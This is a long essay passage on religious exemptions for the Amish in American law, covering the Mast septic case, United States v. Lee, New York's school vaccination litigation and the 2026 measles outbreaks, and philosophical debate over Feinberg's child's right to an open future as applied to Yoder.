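Under strict scrutiny, a government with an excellent purpose can still lose if the claimants show that something less intrusive would work. The Amish are good at this argument because they usually have their own alternative to offer. In Minnesota in the 1980s, some of them refused to put the bright orange triangle for slow vehicles on their buggies and offered to use reflective tape and a red lantern instead. The state's supreme court accepted that these would serve road safety. In *State v. Hershberger* (1990), it protected the drivers under Minnesota's own constitution, after *Smith* had removed the federal ground for their claim.

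The Swartzentruber Amish of Fillmore County, Minnesota, are among the most traditional of about forty Amish affiliations. Justice Neil Gorsuch explains in *Mast v. Fillmore County* (2021) that water enters their houses through a single line, moved by gravity or a hand pump. For years they let their gray water, the water left over from washing dishes and clothes, run off onto their land. In 2013 the county began to require a modern septic system for it. The families replied that their religion forbade the technology, and in 2017 they sued under the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act (RLUIPA).

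They proposed to drain the water into basins of mulch, which would filter out grease and solids. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency refused. According to KARE 11, a Minneapolis television station, the agency began enforcement against 23 families and threatened them with criminal penalties, fines and the loss of their homes. Its expert testified that mulch would work less well than a septic tank and would soon clog, so the families would have to keep digging new pits. The trial court believed the expert, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals affirmed its decision in *Mast v. County of Fillmore* in 2020.

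The U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2021 and told the Minnesota judges to reconsider the case in light of *Fulton*, which partly concerns how precisely a government must state its interest. *Holy Crap* (2021), an article on land-use law, explains that a court must now ask whether the government has a compelling interest in refusing an exception to the particular claimants. Minnesota had to show that its undisputed interest in clean groundwater was strong enough to justify making this small group of farmers install tanks, although the state already excused campers and other outdoor users. Courthouse News quotes Gorsuch accusing the authorities of "precisely the sort of bureaucratic inflexibility RLUIPA was designed to prevent".

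The trial judge ruled for the state a second time in September 2022. On 10 July 2023 the Court of Appeals reversed. Religion Clause's *County Did Not Show Compelling Interest* (2023), a post on a law professor's blog, quotes the court's finding that the trial judge had relied on speculation about what was in Amish gray water, how much water the families used and discharged, and how many households objected. Los Angeles Times' *Court sides with Amish* (2023) reports that the appeals court sent the case back for an order in the families' favour. In WORLD's *No septic required, court tells Amish*, a lawyer for the Amish said the dispute was not over.

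The judges ruled against the state because it had not measured the harm from Amish dishwater, not because they found the water harmless. Good samples from a few farms might have changed the outcome. Burger had likewise held the lack of evidence about Amish who leave against the state. The narrow question also favours small groups. The laundry water of 23 families is probably a trivial share of what enters a county's soil, but that would be true of any 23 families, and a regulator has to consider the total. The judges in *Mast* answered that the state should at least have found out how many households wanted the exception.

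### Who else pays

Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter in Pennsylvania, employed several other Amish men but did not withhold Social Security tax from their wages or pay the employer's share. The Amish regard the care of their old and poor as a religious duty and think it wrong to leave it to government insurance. The Internal Revenue Service billed him for about $27,000. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), Burger, again writing for the Court, accepted that both paying the tax and receiving the benefits would violate the Amish faith, but ruled against Lee.

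Burger reasoned that a national insurance system cannot survive if contributions are voluntary. He also saw no way to distinguish Lee's claim from that of a pacifist who refuses to pay the share of his income tax that funds the army. And he held that people who choose to go into business may not impose the limits of their own conscience on their employees, who would lose the coverage that the law gives other workers. This last reason is about third-party cost, the harm or expense that an exemption places on people outside the exempted group.

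Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought that Burger exaggerated the danger to the system. The Amish supported their own members and wouldn't claim benefits, he reasoned, so a wider exemption might even save the government money. He was more worried that judges would have to decide which religious objections to taxes had merit.

Lee's employees were Amish and presumably shared his objection, but the argument about employees makes more sense if one of them might later leave the church. Someone who left at forty-five would have no work record with Social Security and no congregation to support him in old age. Wisconsin had raised a similar concern in *Yoder* about young people who leave the Amish, and Burger called it speculative.

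Congress had already written an exemption for the Amish, but it was narrower than Lee needed. In 1961 tax officials seized and sold an Amish farmer's horses to collect what he owed, which brought them bad publicity. In 1965 Congress excused self-employed members of religious sects that oppose insurance from Social Security taxes, if the sect had existed since at least the end of 1950 and supported its own dependent members. Anyone who takes the exemption also gives up the benefits. A self-employed farmer who opted out therefore bore most of the cost himself, whereas Lee wanted to opt out on behalf of his workers.

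In 1988 Congress extended the Social Security exemption to employees, provided that employer and employee both belong to a qualifying sect and both apply. That solved Lee's problem and met Burger's objection, because the worker now decides for himself. Legislatures can create such exemptions more easily than courts can, and Congress later created another for Amish teenagers who work in woodshops. But legislatures can also draw arbitrary lines. The Social Security statute excludes a sect founded in 1951, even if it cares for its elderly as well as the Amish do.

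The Court has since made burdens on third parties part of the test under the religious liberty statutes. In *Cutter v. Wilkinson* (2005), a case about prisoners, it said that judges applying RLUIPA must consider the burdens an exemption would place on people who do not benefit from it. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), it excused the religious owners of a craft-shop chain from paying for some kinds of contraception in their employees' health insurance. The majority stressed that insurers could cover the cost, so female employees would lose nothing, but the dissenters did not believe this. The justices have never said how large a burden on others must be to defeat a religious claim.

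### Vaccination in Amish schools

Infectious disease is the obvious hard case for religious exemptions. In *Prince v. Massachusetts*, the child-labour precedent that Burger set aside in *Yoder*, the Court remarked that religious freedom does not include a liberty to expose one's child or the community to communicable disease. It had already upheld compulsory vaccination of adults in 1905 and of schoolchildren in 1922. Most states nonetheless chose to excuse religious objectors, as New York did from 1966 until 2019.

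New York repealed its religious exemption after the state was the centre of the country's worst measles outbreak in over 25 years. The Second Circuit's summary of the record shows why legislators were alarmed. At least 285 schools had vaccination rates below 85 percent in 2013 and 2014, and 170 of those were below 70 percent. In private and religious schools, the share of pupils with religious exemptions rose from 0.54 to 1.53 percent shortly before the repeal. The exemptions were concentrated in certain schools, and up to a fifth of pupils had one at six schools in Rockland County, where the outbreak was worst. New York City officials traced 44 cases to one child with a religious exemption.

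The concentration of vaccine exemptions matters because measles spreads so easily. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one infected person would infect between 12 and 18 others if nobody were immune. If the number is 15, an outbreak shrinks only when more than 14 of every 15 people are immune, or about 93 percent. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97 percent of recipients, so around 96 percent of people need to be vaccinated. A state can reach that average and still have schools where almost nobody is protected.

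The plaintiffs in *Miller* alleged that nearly all Amish schoolchildren were unvaccinated. State health officials audited three Amish schools in late 2021, and the state later fined them a total of $118,000. Dygert Road School was fined $52,000, Twin Mountain $46,000 and Shady Lane $20,000. The maximum fine is $2,000 per pupil per day. For the two larger fines, officials counted each pupil for a single day, which implies 26 pupils at Dygert Road and 23 at Twin Mountain. Shady Lane had supplied no records, so officials assumed one pupil for ten days. These are large sums for country schools, though the state could have sought far more.

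The schools and several parents sued in 2023. They said their faith commands a self-reliant life apart from the modern world, and they objected to what they believe is a link between vaccines and abortion. New York allows unvaccinated children to learn at home, but the plaintiffs said that learning in a group was vital to their children's spiritual development and that the fines would close the schools.

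They lost in the trial court and on appeal. On 8 December 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald*, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*. *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, says the Court had never before set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. The justices gave no reasons. Some readers took the order as a strong hint, and a dissenting judge in another circuit called it a binding instruction to apply *Mahmoud* to vaccine mandates.

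The Second Circuit did not take the hint, if it was one. On 30 June 2026 it ruled against the Amish again.

The first half of its opinion concerns *Smith*. The plaintiffs argued that New York's law was not generally applicable because it excused children for medical reasons. The judges replied that a medical exemption serves the law's own purpose of protecting health. It also covers only the specific vaccine that would harm the child, and parents must renew it every year, whereas the religious exemption covered every vaccine for as long as the child was at school. The plaintiffs also argued that the Amish, being few and living in remote places, must pose less risk than all the state's medically exempt children combined. The judges answered that the legislature feared clusters of unvaccinated children most. Since the plaintiffs conceded that vaccination reduces disease, the law easily passed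 rational basis review.

I find it hard to fault that answer as epidemiology, but it does show how much turns on the level of the test.

Under strict scrutiny, as in *Mast*, New York would have had to prove that these three schools in particular posed a danger, and to explain why a milder measure, such as sending pupils home during an outbreak, would not be enough.

In the second half of the opinion, the judges considered whether *Yoder*, as interpreted in *Mahmoud*, requires strict scrutiny anyway. They held that it does not, because the burden is of a different kind. New York's law sets a health condition for attending school in person. It does not control what Amish children learn, make them affirm any belief or put officials in their parents' place as religious teachers. The plaintiffs objected that their burden must be greater than the one in *Mahmoud*, because parents can answer a storybook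 at home but cannot reverse an injection. The judges replied that the test in *Mahmoud* is the character of a burden, not its severity. They compared the burden to a heavy fine, which may hurt more than a short jail term but is still not imprisonment.

They also relied on *Perry v. Marteney* (2026), in which the Fourth Circuit called West Virginia's vaccination law "a public health measure, not an instrument of ideological indoctrination". The court added that neither *Yoder* nor *Mahmoud* involved a need to protect other people.

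The distinction follows Alito's reading of *Yoder* but fits Sotomayor's less well. If the Amish fathers won because Wisconsin made them do something their religion forbade, parents who believe that vaccination is sinful can make the same objection to New York's requirement. They would still have to overcome the rest of her reading, which keeps *Yoder* narrow. The plaintiffs also have a better argument than the one about injections. If the fines close their schools, the children lose the setting in which the community teaches them its way of life, which is close to what Burger feared. The judges did not really answer this argument. New York could reply that the schools may stay open once the pupils are vaccinated, and that their teaching need not change.

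Harm to third parties explains the result better than the nature of the religious burden does. The exemption in Yoder let children spend two more years at home on the farm, which could not spread disease to a neighbour's baby.

### The measles outbreaks

Measles had spread widely among the Amish before, in Ohio in 2014, after two unvaccinated Amish men brought it home from aid work in the Philippines. Gastañaduy and colleagues (2016), in *A Measles Outbreak in an Underimmunized Amish Community in Ohio*, counted 383 cases, 99 percent of them among the Amish. Only about 14 percent of people in the affected Amish households had received at least one dose of the vaccine, compared with more than 88 percent of other Ohioans. The case count gives some support to the claim that Amish outbreaks stay among the Amish, but this one did so largely because the neighbours were vaccinated.

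The 2026 outbreak in Pennsylvania, which still allows religious exemptions, has been much larger. By 1 October the state had nearly 950 cases and five deaths, according to WPSU's *Fifth measles death in Pa., third in Lancaster County* (2026). Only four cases were in vaccinated people, and none of the five who died had been vaccinated. Two of the five were infants, and the Lancaster County coroner confirmed that one of the infants died of measles. A month later the state had more than 1,350 cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As a historic measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country, more show openness* (2026), and community leaders thought many more people had fallen ill without seeing a doctor.

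The Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Shapiro Administration Hosts Measles Roundtable with Lancaster County Health and Education Leaders* (2026) reports 514 cases and three of the deaths in Lancaster County, which has the country's largest Amish population. That figure covers all residents, not only the Amish. Hindustan Times' *Pennsylvania Races to Stem Measles Outbreak as Amish Wedding Season Draws Crowds* reports that the outbreak has mostly affected the Amish and related communities but has also spread to outsiders. It describes one man who apparently caught measles at a horse auction and then hosted a wedding with hundreds of guests.

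The isolation that the New York plaintiffs relied on is only partial, because the Amish have separate schools and churches but trade with outsiders. Most of the harm from low vaccination still seems to fall on the Amish themselves, and much of it on children. Whether those children count as third parties is a difficult legal question. They belong to the exempted group but did not choose the exemption, and babies too young for the vaccine depend on other families to vaccinate.

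Pennsylvania's response also bears on whether milder means would work. Low vaccination among the Amish stems more from culture and habit than from doctrine, according to the Los Angeles Times, and many families have changed their minds. State nurses gave more than 7,000 doses at 244 temporary clinics. In Chester County, a firehouse clinic drew only a few dozen people. An Amish man then asked a county health official to bring vaccines to his home, where she and her colleagues vaccinated more than 100 people in two days. More than 50 other households have since invited her. Persuasion can do a good deal, although much of this came after people had begun to die.

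James McDonald, New York's health commissioner and the defendant in *Miller*, told the Buffalo television station WKBW that the lack of religious exemptions was critical to the state's record of avoiding such outbreaks. That cannot fully explain the record. If nearly all Amish pupils in New York are unvaccinated, the law has not been protecting their schools. It may have raised vaccination around them, or they may have been lucky so far. New York declared a state disaster emergency over measles in October 2026.

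### Back at the Supreme Court

The Amish plaintiffs have asked the justices to hear *Miller* again, in case No. 26-438. In *Round Two for Religious Freedom*, their lawyer, Siri (2026), quotes the petition's claim that the Amish have long been a "litmus test" of the nation's commitment to religious liberty. The Court had not decided whether to take the case when WKBW reported on it in October, and outside groups were still filing briefs in November. The first petition had asked the Court to reconsider *Smith*. If the justices did that, every general law that burdens somebody's religion, not just vaccine requirements, could face strict scrutiny again.

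Meanwhile the Court has refused immediate relief to parents. In September it turned down a Catholic mother in New York whose son was starting kindergarten. On 3 December 2026 it turned down James Childs, a father in Maine who objects to vaccines that he believes were developed with cells from aborted foetuses. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that his son was due to start eighth grade at a public school and is now taking a remote course that Childs pays for. Maine removed its religious exemption in 2019, and 71 percent of voters backed the change in a referendum the next year. Childs accepted that the state may require vaccination in general, but argued that it could not deny him a religious exemption while allowing medical ones for other children. Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have ruled for the parent in both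 cases.

Refusing an emergency request does not settle the constitutional question, despite NPR's headline. Granting such a request takes five votes, while hearing a case in full takes only four. *As SCOTUS Rejects Emergency Appeal for Religious Exemption to Vaccines*, a CIDRAP News report carried by Homeland Security News Wire, says the scholars interviewed agreed that the Court might soon address religious exemptions from vaccination, and suggests that *Miller* may have the best chance. Childs wanted a public school place for his son. The Amish parents want to keep open private schools that they regard as part of their children's religious upbringing, which brings their claim closer to *Yoder*, but nearly every child in those schools is unvaccinated.

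## The child's right to an open future

Unlike a refusal of vaccines, the exemption in *Yoder* does very little harm to outsiders. If it does harm anyone, most of the harm falls on the children, and Burger said little about what anyone owed them beyond good health and a way to earn a living.

In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a moral right to reach adulthood with a fair range of lives still available, and that parents can violate this right long before the child is old enough to complain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* explains that philosophers distinguish rights that a moral theory supports from rights that the law recognises. A person can therefore accept Feinberg's argument and still think that judges should leave the Amish alone.

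### Feinberg's argument

Feinberg began by sorting rights according to who can hold them. Adults and children both have a right not to be assaulted. Only adults have autonomy rights, such as the right to practise the religion of their choice, because using one requires the ability to reason about how to live. Some rights belong only to children, including what Feinberg called dependency rights, to the food, shelter and protection that children cannot get for themselves. Others are rights in trust. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* quotes the essay at length to explain them. A right in trust resembles an adult's autonomy right, but the child cannot use it yet, and others must save it until he or she can.

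Feinberg's illustration was a baby of two months who cannot walk. Anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate, now, its right to walk down a public pavement later. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Adults have autonomy rights, which protect choices such as what to believe, whom to marry and what work to do.
2. A young child cannot make these choices yet, but will have the same rights on growing up.
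3. Other people can act now in ways that remove a choice before the child is old enough to make it.
4. Removing the choice early wrongs the future adult, much as blocking it later would.
5. Parents and others must therefore hold these rights in trust, and may not close off important options during childhood.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, and most of the later criticism concerns the fourth. Feinberg called the whole set of rights in trust the "right to an open future."

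The right to an open future limits children's choices as well as their parents'. *Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch, 2014) stresses Feinberg's point that protecting a child's later freedom often means overruling the child today. A twelve-year-old boy who wants to quit school, for example, must stay for the sake of his future as an adult. Feinberg differs here from Justice Douglas, who wanted the court to ask the Amish children what they thought. On Feinberg's view, even a sincere, private answer from Frieda Yoder at fifteen would not have settled the matter, because the choice was hers to make as an adult.

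Feinberg based the child's right to an open future on two values, self-determination and self-fulfilment, but saw that both look circular when applied to a child, because her parents help to make the adult she becomes. A person can determine her own life only if she already has a self, and other people shaped that self. What fulfils her depends on her interests, some of which her parents created. Feinberg answered that character forms gradually. A baby already has tendencies from heredity and its earliest surroundings, and at each stage the child contributes more to what it becomes. Murdoch finds this account plausible but partial.

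Feinberg did not object to a religious upbringing as such. He expected parents to "make every reasonable effort to transmit by example and precept their own values". The political theorist William Galston has objected that families inevitably shape their children, and Murdoch replies that Feinberg never denied this. On Feinberg's view, an Amish father may take his daughter to church, dress her plainly and tell her that the world is full of temptation, but he should not limit her to an education that prepares her only for Amish life.

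### Feinberg on the Amish cases

Feinberg wrote that such an education "forecloses irrevocably" a child's other options. The boy may become a pious farmer, but he will find it difficult to become an engineer, a physician or a lawyer. Feinberg credited Burger with sensitivity to the parents but thought he showed very little to a child's interest in choosing his own vocation. Burger had feared that the state, by requiring two more years of school, would largely determine the child's religious future. Feinberg objected that the state's proper reason for intervening is to let the child determine that future later.

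According to Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Feinberg declined to call the decision mistaken. He sided with Justice White, who had joined the majority while calling the case close, although his argument would lead readers to expect him to side with Justice Douglas. He reasoned that the difference between eight and ten years of school is minor for the child but might be crucial to the survival of the Amish.

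Bandman finds this puzzling and perhaps inconsistent. He doubts that many teenagers who stop after eighth grade ever go back for eleventh, even if missing two years of school may seem minor. He would replace the right to an open future with a broader right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom. He compares the Amish children with Martin, a fourteen-year-old whose father believed in mental healing and refused surgery for the boy's cleft palate and harelip. Bandman does not think Martin's agreement with his father makes the refusal acceptable.

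The comparison with surgery is a little unfair to the Amish, because they were offering their children an occupation and a place in a community, while a disfigured jaw does not prepare a child for anything.

Under Feinberg's principle, if Sharon Garber's correspondence courses taught her about as much as a high school would have, her options were still open and Kansas had little reason to object on her behalf. Someone applying the principle would have asked what she was learning, not whether the courses counted as home instruction.

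### Parents as trustees

The word "trust" suggests a comparison with a legal trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit and may not spend it on himself, however good his purposes. The philosopher Richard Arneson and the political scientist Ian Shapiro based a critique of *Yoder* on this idea in their 1996 essay "Democratic Autonomy and Religious Freedom". They argued that parents hold authority over a child's schooling as trustees and may not use it for their own religious ends. Millum describes the essay as an extended defence of children's claim to an education that makes them autonomous, meaning able to reflect critically on their own values.

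If they are right, Burger misdescribed what the fathers were doing. *Parents' Rights and Children's Interests* (1997) helps explain why, using a distinction from the legal scholar James Dwyer. Wearing religious dress or fasting on a holy day mainly concerns the believer's own life, whereas controlling a child's upbringing directs someone else's. An Amish man who refuses to attend high school himself is exercising his religion, but to keep his daughter out, he needs a justification that starts from her interests. The article proposes that courts settle the child's interests first and only then give weight to the parents, the community and the state.

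Amish parents could accept nearly all of this. They believe they are acting for the child's good, and that her salvation matters more than her career. The philosopher Frank Dietrich makes this point about fundamentalist parents in general in *Critical Reflection and the Limits of Parental Authority*. Anyone who calls parents trustees must therefore also say which of the child's interests they hold in trust. Dwyer answers that the state should consider worldly interests and leave spiritual ones aside. That is probably the only workable rule for a court, but an Amish parent will see it as ignoring the child's most important interest.

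Pike (2020) raises more general doubts in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*. He points out that nobody seems to have granted the trust, and that it is unclear how anyone selects the trustees or identifies the beneficiary. Identifying the beneficiary is a real difficulty with a fourteen-year-old, since a girl who is glad to leave school may regret it as an adult.

Still, the trustee view exposes a weakness in White's and Feinberg's reasoning, since both counted the survival of the Amish community in favour of the exemption. Any court would remove a trustee who spent a ward's inheritance to save a failing church, even if the church deserved saving. If two years of school are worth something to the child, the community's need for her to miss them is no reason to take them away. Feinberg can only reply that the schooling is worth very little to her, and he had little evidence for that.

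### Davis and the wider use of the idea

The bioethicist Dena Davis did most to extend the argument beyond schooling. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, Davis (1997) used *Yoder*, then twenty-five years old, to examine subjects that seem remote from the Amish, including female genital mutilation and cochlear implants. She grants that the Amish exemption looks fairly harmless because of who the Amish are. She uses her other cases to test whether one would accept the same reasoning from a community whose practices permanently alter the body.

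Cochlear implants are the closest parallel. The device gives a deaf child some hearing and works best if implanted early. Deaf parents may refuse it because they want their child to grow up in their signing community, much as the Amish fathers wanted their children to grow up Amish. By the time the child can decide for herself, the best years for learning to use an implant have passed.

Davis's clearest example is sterilisation. A young child cannot reproduce, but sterilising her takes away a choice she would have had as an adult. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, credits Davis with developing the principle and considers whether it also covers circumcision without a medical reason. Feldman (2021), in *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, suggests that children may have a right to be vaccinated, and that states which let parents refuse may be violating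 it. If so, an unvaccinated Amish baby would have a complaint against the exemption even if the baby never infected anyone.

In these medical cases the loss is usually physical and often permanent. A missed year of algebra does no physical harm and can be made up later, so Feinberg's argument is harder to defend for schooling than for the examples his followers prefer.

### Two eighteen-year-olds

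Suppose Ruth grew up in an Old Order Amish family, left school after eighth grade, and has spent four years working on the farm and at a market stall. She has not yet joined the church. Emily grew up in a suburb and has just finished high school. Both are bright and healthy. The costs below are rough guesses.

| Life | What it would cost Ruth | What it would cost Emily |
|---|---|---|
| Amish farmer and mother | Baptism and a lifelong vow; she already has the language, the skills and the relatives | Learning the German dialect, giving up her car, her phone and college, and persuading a congregation to accept her |
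| Market trader or baker | Almost nothing; she does it now | Some months of learning on the job |
| Nurse | Perhaps a year or two of study for a high-school equivalency diploma, then two to four years of training | Two to four years of training |
| Physician | The same catching up, with much more science, then eleven years or more | Eleven years or more |
| Concert violinist | Almost certainly out of reach | Almost certainly out of reach unless she began as a child |

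Emily can easily take up far more ways of life than Ruth can, and many of them pay well. But Feinberg's "irrevocably" is too strong for most of what Ruth has lost. She can still become a nurse, though it would be hard, because she would have to study algebra at eighteen while supporting herself, possibly with parents who think she is making a terrible mistake.

Money and time are only part of the difference between Ruth and Emily. Millum distinguishes four things that an upbringing affects: a person's basic capacities, her skills, the options open to her, and her preferences. Ruth and Emily can both think for themselves, so they are equal in basic capacities. Their skills and options differ, as the table shows, and their preferences very likely do too. Ruth may never seriously consider medicine, and Emily would hardly think of joining the Amish.

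### Whether anyone can keep every option open

In some passages, Feinberg wrote that education should send a child into the world with "as many open opportunities as possible". On this maximum reading, parents must preserve or provide every option they feasibly can. Elsewhere he spoke only of certain key options. On the adequate reading, a child needs enough good options and the skills to choose among them, and parents need not preserve the rest. Millum calls these the strong and moderate interpretations.

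The maximum reading faces immediate objections. The philosopher Claudia Mills questioned in 2003 whether keeping a child's future open is either possible or desirable, as Murdoch reports. It is not literally possible, because an hour spent practising the violin cannot be spent swimming, and by eighteen those hours have made one child a musician and another a swimmer. Counting the remaining options does not help much, because it is unclear whether accountant and auditor, for example, are two lives or one. A child who spends a month in each of six religions also learns very little about what it is like to belong to one.

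Millum points out that adults' right to political speech covers publishing a newspaper and broadcasting on television, and that parents who had to equip a child to do all this would go bankrupt. Millum also gives examples against a weaker duty, under which parents need only refrain from closing options. Graeme's local sect admits only people who were baptised as infants, and he turns down its offer to baptise his baby daughter for free. Shamina takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one language fewer. Both parents have made some adult life unavailable or harder to reach, but it is hard to believe that either has violated a child's rights.

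A secular upbringing can also close off options for a child. Graeme's daughter, for example, loses a religion because he kept her out of it.

The best reply is to defend a narrower right, as the philosopher Mianna Lotz does in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006). In the conclusion that Millum quotes, parents must help to provide "a range of feasible and valuable options" and must develop the child's ability to find information, reflect critically and deliberate independently. This standard doesn't require counting the child's options. Shamina's son will have plenty of choices without the extra language, and Graeme's daughter will have plenty without the sect. A father who trained his son solely to run the family shop, and discouraged all questions about it, would not meet the standard.

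Lotz's version of the right also places some limits on ordinary parents. She concludes that atheist parents should not stop their child from attending a church meeting if the child wants to go. Millum agrees, but thinks that respect for the child's current wishes explains this conclusion just as well.

The narrower right survives Mills's objection, but someone has to decide how many options are enough and which are valuable. Feinberg seemed to avoid that decision by starting from the rights that adults uncontroversially have and working back to what children need. Once we protect only some of the choices that adults may make, we need a reason for picking those beyond the fact that adults may make them.

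### Whether the right adds anything

Millum objects that nothing in Feinberg's essay proves the right exists. He argues that Feinberg's example of a baby whose legs are cut off is misleading, because the act violates the baby's bodily integrity now and would be wrong even if the baby were never going to walk. The same is true of Davis's example of a sterilised child. Both children also lose a basic capacity, whereas Ruth loses only some uses of capacities she still has. Millum compares her situation to the right to own property, which every adult has but which doesn't entitle anyone to a particular house.

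Millum then disputes the step from a child's future autonomy to duties toward her now. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she has permission, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A small child has no autonomous decisions to respect yet. Nobody may choose her religion or job for her once she is grown, but Millum argues that this does not rule out making such choices for her while she is a child.

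The argument may prove too much. If a father signs a contract that binds his five-year-old daughter to marry a neighbour's son at twenty, he overrides no decision of hers, but anyone who later enforces the contract overrides an adult's choice. It seems reasonable to say that the father wronged that adult when he signed, fifteen years earlier, and Feinberg's fourth step looks sound for such cases.

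Ruth's case is different, though, because at twenty no contract stops her from choosing any occupation she likes. She lacks preparation, but an adult's right to choose an occupation does not include a right to be qualified for it. So the repaired argument rules out binding a child in advance, but it does not establish how much schooling parents must provide.

Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, goes further and argues that no version of the right to an open future is useful. Where claims made in its name are justified, the child's interests or some other uncontroversial right already justify them. He applies this argument to genetic testing for adult-onset disorders and to selecting embryos for disabilities, and concludes that talk of an open future obscures what matters.

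Accepting this criticism of Feinberg does not vindicate Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion in *Yoder*. A teenager has an interest in knowing enough mathematics to change her mind about farming, and a court can weigh that interest without calling it a right in trust. Feinberg's contribution was modest, but the majority would have benefited from his reminder that the interest belongs to the child and that she may need the knowledge as an adult.

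### Whether the demand is neutral

Many liberals think the state should not take sides on what makes a life worth living. Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* describes this idea as a generalisation of religious toleration, with the state staying out of disputes about the good life just as it stays out of disputes about baptism. Could such a state require that Amish children have more options?

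If every life open to Ruth were also open to Emily, officials could tell Ruth's parents that a suburban education takes nothing away and adds a great deal, so she cannot lose by it, whatever she turns out to want. In *Liberalism, Neutrality, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2020), Dietrich denies that Emily has all of Ruth's options. He accepts that mainstream society offers many more options, but they do not include all the Amish ones. Emily's suburban upbringing has deprived her of a childhood in a close religious community and, in practice, of most of her chance of an Amish adulthood. To say that she is better off, the state must hold that choosing among many lives is better than growing up securely inside one, which the Amish do not believe.

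A state that relies on this judgement is practising what philosophers call perfectionism, because it promotes an ideal of the good life. Dietrich thinks perfectionism has troubling implications and would rather leave fundamentalist parents largely alone.

Dietrich partly answered his own objection a year later, in *Critical Reflection and the Limits of Parental Authority*. An autonomous person needs an inner capacity to choose as well as a range of options. She has to know roughly what the alternatives are, have fairly stable goals, be able to rethink those goals, and not be too frightened to act on her conclusions. Dietrich argues that a neutral state may protect the ability to re-evaluate a life plan because it is useful to children of pious and secular parents alike. A believer, for example, may need it to tell a good preacher from a bad one.

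Dietrich's examples suggest that this would demand little of parents. They may teach that divorce is a grave sin, but may not tell a daughter that she has no legal way to leave a marriage. They may teach that God created mankind in its present form, but may not keep their children from learning about Darwin. Parents who regard computers as a sinful distraction need not help a gifted child become a programmer, though the child should have a chance to discover the gift, especially at school. Dietrich thinks most religious families already do enough, so the state would rarely have grounds to intervene.

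One can fairly ask whether Amish families do enough, because many of their children attend schools run by the community, where they may never discover a gift for programming. Dietrich's standard would at least let a state ask what those schools teach through eighth grade. It gives much weaker support to requiring two years of high school for everyone.

A bolder reply is that neutrality is a poor rule for raising children. According to *The problems of liberal neutrality in upbringing*, political liberals of this kind let parents pass on any doctrine as long as the child becomes a reasonable citizen. Parents may then justly teach bizarre beliefs that will later damage the child's welfare. A liberal who finds that unacceptable is already using some view of a good life to judge how children should be raised, and can hardly reject Feinberg for doing the same.

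### Lives that their owners endorse

*How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, by Kyla Ebels-Duggan, begins with the fact that the Amish want their children to live by Amish values of their own accord, and that the upbringing has failed if they do not. Feinberg's followers tend to overlook this. An Amish woman of forty who runs her household by convictions she has held since baptism is living by values she endorses. If that is autonomy, Ruth may end up as autonomous as Emily. The political theorist Shelley Burtt has defended Amish upbringing along similar lines.

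Ebels-Duggan thinks Feinberg also wants other lives to seem like real possibilities to Ruth. But good parents deliberately put some possibilities out of reach. They hope their children will grow up unable to take a completely selfish life seriously, and nobody accuses them of closing off a future. So parents have to decide which options should seem possible to their children, and they can only use their own values to decide. The Amish make the same kind of decision but reach a different answer, and they believe they are withholding nothing worth having.

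She concludes that the objection to the Amish is really an objection to what they teach. Feinberg can grant that a farming life devoted to God is a good life, but he cannot accept the Amish belief that it is the only good one. That is a substantive disagreement about how people should live, and a state that enforces school attendance on that basis can no longer claim that it is merely protecting the children's freedom to choose.

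The best answer is that parents may discourage selfishness because selfish people harm others, and one can say so without settling what makes a life worthwhile. Nobody is harmed if Ruth becomes a nurse. Her parents may believe that her soul is in danger, but they can try to persuade her of it throughout her childhood and afterwards without keeping her from learning chemistry.

Ebels-Duggan anticipates part of this, arguing that choosing which skills to teach raises the same problem as choosing which ways of life to present as real options, since no school teaches everything. That is true, but skills are less partisan than creeds. Reading, arithmetic and some science are useful in a wide range of lives, including Amish ones, and a girl can learn them without anyone telling her that her parents are wrong. This defence is weaker for high school, because much of what the Amish dislike there is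 the company and the competition. Her criticism holds on that point, because someone who wants Ruth in high school so that she will meet other ways of living thinks Ruth's parents are wrong about the value of meeting them.

### How the two readings judge Yoder

On the maximum reading, Wisconsin should have won easily, because two more years of school would have opened many careers to the Amish children with only modest drawbacks. But on the same reading, Wisconsin would be wrong to let anyone leave school at sixteen, and Emily's parents would be at fault for raising a daughter who cannot milk a cow or speak a second language. Someone who counts options should also worry about Burger's prediction that compulsory high school would undermine the community. If he was right, the next generation might not be able to choose Amish life. That single way of life would probably not outweigh so many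 careers in the count, but the method is flawed because it relies on counting at all.

On the adequate reading, the outcome depends on how well eight grades and a farm apprenticeship prepare someone who leaves. White took a similar approach when he looked for proof that the children could not catch up later. The inconsistency that troubled Bandman arises because Feinberg stated his principle in the language of the maximum reading but judged *Yoder* by the adequate one. The adequate reading is the better of the two, and it makes his verdict depend on what happens to those who leave. The exemption looks tolerable if someone like Ruth can usually reach a nursing course after a year of evening classes, but not if most who try give up.

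The adequate reading also allows remedies other than compulsory high school. A state could offer free classes to any adult who left school at fourteen and pay their living costs while they study, so that an Amish father would not have to choose between following his church and paying a fine. This offer would help Ruth only if she had learned enough by then to know what she was missing.

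## What is known about how Amish children fare

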